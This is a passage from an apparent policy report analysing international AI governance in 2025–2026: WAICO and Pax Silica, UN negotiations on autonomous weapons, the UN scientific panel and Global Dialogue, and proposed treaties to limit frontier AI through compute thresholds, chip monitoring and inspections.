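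Small states with something to offer do well in coalitions. Singapore is a hub for trade and technology, and Israel has strengths in cybersecurity and defence. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's AI directorate, called the San Francisco agreement "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The phrase is less apt for a country that offers its partners only customers than for one whose expertise they need.

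Membership in Pax Silica has not guaranteed access to American technology. On 25 June 2026, when 35 economies endorsed the statement on AI opportunity, the US government was still barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Britain and Japan were founding members of Pax Silica, but their companies had lost access along with other foreign companies.

### What this does for safety

WAICO's founders want AI to be safe, and Xi called for it to stay under human control. But the organisation has no power to test models, and its treaty excludes military AI. China is the only signatory with developers near the frontier, so a limit agreed within WAICO would in practice apply to Chinese companies, which Beijing can already regulate. This would change if the United States joined, as China's ambassador to Washington proposed in November (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC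 summit*). For now, WAICO's main contribution to safety could be training officials in countries without an AI regulator.

Pax Silica is more directly connected to one danger, the theft of models. The terms "software" and "knowledge" in the San Francisco text could include model weights, and a thief who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. At the November meeting, the Emirati delegate discussed the security of advanced models with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. However, the signatories did not commit developers to any tests or mention loss of control.

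The effect of the coalition's chip controls on the race is uncertain. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, safety rises if there are fewer teams or less enmity between them. With μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, four teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. If the controls removed two of the teams, safety would rise to 1. But if they also doubled the enmity between the remaining two, safety would stay at 0.5.

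The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report written largely at Chinese institutions, also argues that technology controls have not stopped AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate on its risks. China has an interest in that conclusion, and controls can slow a rival without stopping it. The claim about cooperation is harder to dismiss, since any agreement to limit frontier AI would need China's consent.

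The same controls could help enforce such an agreement. A coalition that supplies most of the world's advanced chips could refuse them to a state that broke a limit on training, the kind of penalty needed to resolve a prisoner's dilemma. This penalty would work only against states that depend on those chips, and would leave the United States to police itself. President Donald Trump does not want a limit in any case. Four days after the San Francisco signing, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*).

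## 2013 to 2026: the United Nations on autonomous weapons and civilian AI

The United Nations includes the members of WAICO and Pax Silica as well as the many countries in neither. It deals with autonomous weapons and civilian AI on separate tracks. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, under a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The civilian track is newer and comes from the General Assembly, which can decide by vote. The weapons talks cover a much narrower subject than frontier AI, but few attempts to agree on a limit for any use of AI have lasted as long. The United States, China and Russia all take part in them.

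### One objection is enough

Autonomous weapons came up at the UN in 2013, when Christof Heyns, who reported to the Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, warned of machines that target people automatically. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that his warning led to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The CCW has 128 parties, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Many governments want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

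Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon is one that, after a person activates it, selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Such a weapon need not use AI, and the definition excludes drones whose pilots make those decisions remotely.

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single party can stop a new protocol. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so an objector can prevent all the others from adopting rules that it could simply have declined to join. Opponents of a treaty have used this power, or the threat of it, for years:

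- **2018.** The United States and Russia thwarted a move towards binding restrictions, according to Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*.
- **2021.** Russia and other opponents kept a group of government experts from submitting a report on its work. That year's review conference could agree only on ten more days of talks (Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*).
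- **2023.** Russia held up the annual meeting for more than a day by blocking its rules of procedure, as Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* describes.

The 2023 meeting gave the experts a new task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, calls this a carefully crafted formula. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that wanted opposite outcomes could accept the same wording.

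### What consensus did to the text

The experts met for 30 days over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised their working draft as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". That condition makes early concessions safer, but it also lets any delegation reopen the whole text on the last day.

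Several delegations did so in September 2026. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states responsible. It lists what the final version lost:

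- references to the design and development of the weapons
- the link to international law as a whole, leaving only the laws of war
- any mention of ethics
- the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The experts adopted the remaining text by consensus on 4 September. It describes what an autonomous weapon is, states that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. In den Bosch called it a "monumental result". His summary also mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances, so the text keeps some of the idea of predictability without using the word.

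Some governments accepted the text while insisting that it changed nothing. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to human control created no new legal standard and that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Russia said each state should decide for itself how to exercise control.

Opponents point out that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Russia told the other parties that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and expected the weapons to have large advantages, including in reducing harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, replies that commanders cannot follow those laws with a weapon whose effects they cannot predict or limit. Commanders have to distinguish civilians from fighters and judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.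 Better sensors might help with the first task, but the second depends on what else is happening around the target, and the commander remains responsible even when nobody could have foreseen the strike. The removal of "predictability" was therefore a substantive change.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By September, 76 states already wanted to negotiate binding rules, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for quick adoption of binding rules.

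Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents, chiefly because they did not want a binding result, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026). Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. Diplomats quoted by The Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

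The delegates agreed at about half past four on Saturday morning. The table compares the result with what each side had wanted.

| | Supporters of a treaty | United States and other opponents | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | One year (ICRC and campaigners) | Five years (United States) | Two years |
| Legal force | Binding | Non-binding | Undecided; the experts will make a recommendation |
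| Task | "Negotiate" an instrument | Some delegations rejected that word | "Elaborate" an instrument |
| Final decision | | | By consensus |

The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed to reporters that the word "negotiate" was in dispute (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

The 70 parties that had already declared their support made up 55% of the total, enough to win a simple majority vote. A two-thirds majority would have required 86 parties, which was probably within reach if nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules. Under the consensus rule, a single party could block a decision even if the other 127 supported it.

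The consensus rule also affects what governments are willing to offer. Panama has the same veto as Russia, but can use it only to block an agreement. If the talks fail, a state that wants to develop autonomous weapons remains free to do so, while a state that wants limits gets none. The state that wants limits therefore has more reason to give way, and the text gets weaker until the most reluctant government will accept it.

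### Progress or delay?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Thöni agreed. After more than ten years of discussion, the parties had decided for the first time to draw up an instrument instead of just discussing its elements. They had also kept the leading military powers, whose weapons matter most, in the talks.

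Campaigners saw it as another delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said governments had settled for talking about the weapons for a fourteenth year. His colleague Anna Hehir told NPR that the weapons would probably spread because individuals, criminals and armed groups could buy or even build some of them, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Nuclear weapons are much harder to obtain, so a two-year delay may do more harm here than in a negotiation about warheads.

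The task has changed, as the favourable reading holds, but governments again left open the question of legal force, which they have argued about since at least 2018. The states that refused a binding text in November can refuse one in 2028 under the same rule, so the new mandate sets them a deadline but gives them no reason to change their position.

Technology is also making it harder to enforce a line between autonomous weapons and those under human control. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine can steer themselves over the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones. Public information does not always show how much a human was involved in a particular strike. A treaty that required human control would need some way to check this after a strike, perhaps from protected records inside the weapon, and armies would be reluctant to give those records to a rival.

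The conference also split the EU. Three of the seven states that proposed negotiations (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) are members, while The Guardian listed France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. The newspaper also reported that European states in general supported a new protocol or were open to one, so the French and German position may have been less firm than the list suggests. Because the AI Act doesn't cover military AI, Ireland could campaign for a weapons treaty in its own name, but it had to do so without the EU's full support.

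### The General Assembly's votes

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the secretary-general |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to future negotiations |
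| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The 2026 vote took place in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

Support stayed about the same as the requests became stronger, which suggests that most governments meant what they said. But opposition from the major powers hardened. The United States and Israel did not vote against the 2024 resolution, which three states opposed, but they voted against the next two, along with Russia, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained both times. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, describes China's position as calculated ambiguity, because Beijing says it will favour a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

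These resolutions are recommendations and do not legally bind states. Their limits were especially clear in December 2025, when the Assembly "demanded" human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, four of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, voted against the resolution.

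Sponsors face pressure to weaken a text even when it needs only a majority vote. Strong opposition from a few states, above all the United States, kept the 2024 resolution from starting treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The sponsors had more than enough votes to overrule the United States, but most of them did not want a treaty without the main military powers.

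States could still negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments frustrated with the CCW negotiated a ban on cluster munitions elsewhere and adopted it in 2008. The UN General Assembly launched the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 95 states had signed by December 2025. Both treaties are far stricter than anything the United States or Russia would have accepted, and neither country has joined either one. Supporters hope that such bans make a weapon disreputable even among states that don't join. The evidence for that is mixed, as both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022.

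### The scientific panel

The General Assembly's votes have achieved more on civilian AI than on autonomous weapons. In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a declaration in which they agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The Assembly set up both by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. Their work excludes military AI.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Each year they are to summarise the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without telling governments what to do. The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar purpose, but its mandate came from the Bletchley summit, while the panel's comes from the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote.

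The consensus ended when the General Assembly voted on the panel's members. In February 2026 it approved the secretary-general's 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The United States lost this vote, and the panel started work anyway. The Assembly can appoint experts and set up bodies by majority because those decisions don't require the states that voted against them to obey, while a rule for American laboratories or Russian drones would work only if the United States or Russia obeyed it. This is probably why the UN has created new institutions for AI but has not set limits on it.

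The panel published its preliminary findings in July 2026, days before the first Dialogue. It warned that the evidence needed to govern AI well might arrive only after the time to act had passed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). For example, waiting for proof that a model can help build a biological weapon could mean waiting until somebody has used it that way, while acting early means restricting models that might turn out to be harmless. A scientific panel can clarify the uncertainty, but governments still have to decide which risk to accept.

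The American vote against appointing the panel's members also makes it harder for the panel to give rivals a shared view of the danger. The United States can easily dismiss the panel's findings, and its companies lead the field.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. Participation was much wider than for the Bletchley Declaration, which about 30 countries had agreed to. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting, which gave two small states a prominent role.

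Before the meeting, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means help with skills, infrastructure and access to technology. Most of the other groups put safety first.

This supports the claim, which also came up at New Delhi, that most states want access to AI more urgently than limits on it, though governments can want both. It is better evidence than a list of endorsements because governments were stating their own priorities instead of approving a host's text. But the groups outside government chose to write in, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to do so, so these groups' preference for safety may not be typical of the public.

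### How groups of states negotiate

At the UN, states often agree on a position as a group and let one member speak for all of them. The largest group is the G77, which has more than 130 developing countries and usually speaks together with China. The African Group consists of the UN's 54 African members. The EU speaks for its 27 members but has no vote of its own in the General Assembly.

In Geneva, the statement of the G77 and China made no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom, according to EJIL: Talk!, while the EU called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". Access to the technology came up repeatedly and, according to the analysis, was the subject on which the Dialogue was most likely to produce commitments.

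| Group | What it asked for | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| G77 and China | Access to AI and help with building capacity | Both are on the Dialogue's agenda, along with computing skills and open-source software |
| African Group | Binding rules on autonomous weapons, in a September 2026 appeal by Algeria | Two more years of work on a text whose legal force is undecided |
| EU | AI based on human rights law | Human rights are on the agenda, but the participants did not share a common view of them |

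Getting a topic on the agenda is a modest result, and it is hard to credit to one group. The resolution that set the topics passed by consensus, so each side could have accepted the other's theme in exchange for its own. The Dialogue was a discussion, not a treaty negotiation, so nobody can measure influence by comparing drafts.

African states' joint appeal added a lot of support for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but an objection from Russia alone could still block it. The African Union's AI strategy, which is mostly about development, gave its members little to bargain with in talks about weapons. In the General Assembly, by contrast, the African Group's 54 votes are more than a quarter of the total, so anyone who wants a large majority has good reason to negotiate with the group.

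A small state gives up less in these groups than in the EU's common system for treaties. Uruguay belongs to the G77 but called for AI based on human rights law in its own statement. Finland spoke separately even though the EU had made a statement. Groups can pool votes and save small delegations work, but they cannot force members to support the common line. A position acceptable to more than 130 governments tends to leave out whatever they disagree about, which may be why the G77 statement did not mention human rights.

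### Universality and its limits

The case for working through the UN is that AI affects countries that have no part in building it. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says that no country can deal with AI's risks or opportunities alone, and that governance should reflect more than the priorities of the most technologically advanced countries. A government left out of the discussions is also less likely to cooperate later. It might, for example, agree to host a data centre for a developer trying to escape another country's rules.

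The objection to these meetings is that they let governments appear to act without accepting any obligations. UN officials have been open about the problem. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". According to Stokel-Walker, Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

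The UN's other initiative that week is open to the same criticism. Its AI for Good Global Commission includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no one from civil society, universities, or the American or Chinese governments. The commission is meant to widen access and build trust, and has no power to make rules. It is modelled on a broadband commission founded in 2010, though a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

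Technical standards may matter more. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for testing foundation models, and Chinese institutions lead the effort to turn it into a working system. Companies can adopt a standard without waiting for a treaty, and a common test is useful to any inspector. But the people who write a test also decide what counts as safe, and many governments lack the engineers to help write one, even if every country has a formal seat.

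Universal participation therefore suits tasks such as training officials or sharing tests, which work better with more participants and need no policing. A limit on frontier AI would initially need the consent of only a few particular governments, but each would want proof that the others were complying. Almost 170 delegations can't supply that proof, though they could press those governments to seek it.

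The division between the two tracks also leaves a gap. The Dialogue and the panel deal only with civilian AI, and the CCW talks deal only with weapons. A military laboratory that trained a highly capable general-purpose model but did not put it in a weapon would fall outside both. In December 2025 the Assembly voted by 167 to 5 for informal exchanges in Geneva on the wider military uses of AI, with the United States and Russia voting against.

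The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, while the weapons experts are still working on their text. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards, said that reaching an AI treaty before then would be "difficult".

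## 2025 and 2026: proposals for a treaty to limit advanced AI

The most detailed drafts of a treaty to limit frontier AI come from researchers, not governments. Two public appeals in 2025 asked for such limits. In September more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. In October tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Neither appeal explained how to enforce a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve that problem.

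### A limit led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty of 18 November 2025 has 15 articles. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while leaving today's AI in use.

The draft puts the United States and China in charge. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The two countries would therefore found a coalition and bring in all the others. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, check how their owners use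 them and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately for 30 days.

Other members would have little say, because the council could amend the treaty without their consent and would not have to adopt their suggestions. A state that joined to restrain the two leaders would also have to accept whatever they later agreed between themselves.

| Training run | Rule |
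|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved methods only; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions such as medical AI |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The ban would cover models trained with much less computation than the most advanced ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the treaty's limit allows, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk only at ten times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the treaty's limit. Companies could keep running those models but could not develop them much further. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

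### What 16 chips can do

Owners must register any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with exactly 16 does not have to register. Suppose that person wants to train a forbidden model in secret. With low-precision arithmetic and half of its capacity in use, which is optimistic but realistic, each chip performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so 16 chips perform 1.58 × 10^16. The time needed to reach the limit is

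10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years.

The same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in 7.3 days, and 10^23 FLOP, the limit on retraining an existing model, in 73 days. This leaves a gap in the rules, because an unregistered owner could break the retraining limit.

The 16 chips would take two years to train a model that was unremarkable in 2025. As algorithms have improved, though, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. The table shows what the 16 chips could do if that continued.

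| Years of further progress | Computation for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days |

The draft therefore also restricts research. Members would ban or supervise work on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread over many small sites and on more efficient AI chips. They would also stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Research on narrow uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so inspectors could interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

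Scher and colleagues call the restriction regrettable but necessary, and the arithmetic supports them, but it is less clear that the restriction would work. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. They also judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much of the research themselves. That judgement looks much weaker now, because AI does a growing share of the work at the leading laboratories, and the treaty would leave those models running. A ban would probably still slow progress a lot, since most researchers want to work legally and publish openly, but the 16-chip threshold would have to keep falling.

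### Finding the chips

Members would move registered clusters into monitored buildings, or let inspectors monitor them where they are. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun samples of the declared work. If nobody could verify what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

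A government could hide a cluster, but according to the draft, the clusters that can do the most damage are also the easiest to find.

| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When inspectors should know of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites can detect the largest sites and the power lines that feed them. For smaller ones, authorities would rely on sales records, technicians and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. These methods would work fairly well against one giant secret data centre, but less well against smaller clusters. The treaty text gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold, but in the appendix the researchers expect the smallest ones to take two years. They also estimate that smugglers have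 brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for 100 clusters of 1,000 chips each, and sales records would be of little help in finding them.

Inspections on suspicion have a bigger weakness, which is that the council orders them by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Any member can request an inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's order. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft therefore allows inspections to be forced on any country except the two whose race it is mainly meant to stop. To hold each other to the treaty, those two would have to rely on their own intelligence services and the threat to start racing again.

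Inspectors could also misuse what they learn. Scher and colleagues would have them read code and data on site, log every access and take nothing away, and would allow lighter inspection of military facilities. These safeguards might satisfy the United States and China, since each would be inspecting the other. They offer much less reassurance to a British or Japanese company, which would have to show its training code to inspectors from both countries. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to those two governments.

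Governments could also use the monitoring of chips and researchers to repress people at home. The researchers proposing the treaty reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence first, leaving perhaps ten people or fewer in control of it. That is a reason to accept some risk of abuse if superintelligence is close, but it does not protect a dissident computer scientist in a country that already abuses its powers. The draft's whistleblower rules would help only people who had a violation to report.

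### Countries outside, and force

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the treaty. Even sales of the equipment between members would need the council's consent. The Dutch government would therefore need American and Chinese approval before ASML could ship a machine to Germany.

In a separate essay, MIRI answers the objection that one reckless country outside the treaty could make everyone else's restraint pointless. MIRI argues that such a country could not make advanced chips on its own, and its existing chips would wear out. Members would ban imports of its AI services and make it illegal for their own researchers to help it. Countries that joined would get access to shared computing power, and poorer ones would get help with the costs of monitoring.

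The essay cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with states that seek dangerous technology. North Korea is an awkward example because it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Nuclear non-proliferation can survive a few failures, but in MIRI's view a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. The essay's argument about chips is much stronger than the one from precedent.

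If trade measures failed, members could, as a last resort, sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The draft justifies this with the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies to armed attacks, and many international lawyers would not accept that a training run is one. Members would promise not to retaliate against such a strike. A nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would have made no such promise, so a strike on it could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

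A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

Nobody expects governments to accept all this at once. MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual route:

1. The United States and China promise not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about major training runs and disclose what their most important systems can do.
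3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them together.
4. The treaty takes effect, and other countries join.

The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, because each side would learn more about what the other was doing.

### Whether the halt is worth its cost

A halt would delay whatever medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth more capable AI would have brought. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) responds that countries have made far greater sacrifices to defeat a common enemy. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States over 40% of its annual output, and Churchill and Stalin became allies to fight Hitler. On this view, the United States and China would also cooperate if they saw superintelligence as an equally serious threat.

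The comparison explains why rivals might cooperate, but the threat from Germany's army was obvious, and MIRI accepts that the danger from AI is less clear. MIRI expects it to become clearer with time, which could help or could come too late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could set off an intense arms race. Evidence that convinces governments of the danger might also convince them that such AI is within reach and worth racing for.

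Many people doubt the risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view that developers are on course to fail at controlling superintelligence. They argue instead that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, which means most put it lower. This argument gives someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand little reason to change their mind, and that person could reasonably consider a halt of several decades too great a sacrifice. The argument is stronger against people who put the risk at around 10% and still want to continue.

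Enough fear of catastrophe might make a treaty unnecessary, as it does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But they also list the lack of ways to verify an agreement as one of the practical obstacles to a joint moratorium.

### When the limit should end

A government is unlikely to sign an agreement to limit AI without knowing how the agreement might end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), presented at a workshop in Seoul in July, examines how an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit training computation might end.

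The signatories would first have to agree on what the limit was for, such as preventing rogue AI, engineered pandemics, a breakdown of military deterrence or mass unemployment. A government worried mainly about pandemics could be ready to lift the limit once models reliably refused to help with biological weapons, while one worried about rogue AI would want to keep it.

Finke judges possible exit conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning whether the condition is met only when the danger has passed. The others are how much freedom the condition leaves each state, how easily everyone can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

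| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom of states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
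| Decide the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, gets a high score for accuracy, but it is hard to define. One possible test would be to pay people to try to break a model's safeguards. In one such exercise, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted the limit too early.

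The scores are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. For example, a lack of incidents gets a medium score for accuracy, although Finke says it is far from clear that safety under a limit predicts safety without one.

Earlier arms treaties offer little help, because none that Finke reviewed specifies when its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave. START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear forces, had a 15-year term with possible five-year extensions and let either side withdraw on six months' notice. The Soviet Union collapsed long before the 15 years were up. New START, its 2010 successor, had a ten-year term, allowed one extension of up to five years, and required only three months' notice to withdraw. The parties extended it shortly before it expired. Russia later suspended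 its participation, accusing the United States of violations, and the treaty has since lapsed.

For AI, this record suggests that governments should agree on the next stage well before the deadline, and should expect a party to stop cooperating without formally leaving. A lapse would also be more dangerous for AI than for missiles. Countries need years to build new missiles, but an AI company that expected a limit to expire could collect chips and data in advance and start training the day after it ended.

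Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. This provision is meant to let members respond if a country outside the treaty begins to catch up.

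Finke's plan gives more power to the party that wants to resume development, because that party can end the limit by refusing to extend it. MIRI's draft has no end date, and its council needs consensus to relax the limit, so the more cautious superpower can keep it in place. Finke's plan is probably easier to sign but also easier to escape. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide on the next phase if full agreement looked unlikely. This would reduce the problem, but the signatories would then argue over who belonged to the group.

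Public opinion might make a limit politically possible. Finke considers support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain, where pollsters have asked about it, but finds little data elsewhere. Support for slower AI is also limited evidence that voters would accept a treaty, since they could still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

### Middle powers without the superpowers

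Both plans need the United States and China to sign. Another proposal covers what other influential countries, called middle powers, could do if those two refuse.

It argues that a middle power loses no matter who wins the race. If the winner cannot control its superintelligence, everyone may die. If it can, the winner may permanently dominate all other countries, and its rival may start a war to prevent that. A country that allies with one side is betting that its protector will keep control of the technology and then respect an ally it no longer needs.

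A post from Forethought gives the opposite advice. It predicts that American companies will build superintelligence and argues that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should help the United States, using America's need for allies against China as bargaining power. This would require less of them, but their bargaining power would last only until the race is won, so they would need promises that still held afterwards.

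Under the middle-power proposal, members would accept limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft and put pressure on countries that did not:

- They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to them, and restrict imports of their AI services.
- They would agree on red lines for AI research, with a penalty for crossing each one, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation.
- They would apply each penalty together, so that the target could not easily punish one country for it.
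- In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. This threshold would spare the first few signatories from facing a superpower alone. As more countries joined, those outside would lose more by staying out. Eventually one superpower might join to put its rival at a disadvantage, leaving that rival isolated.

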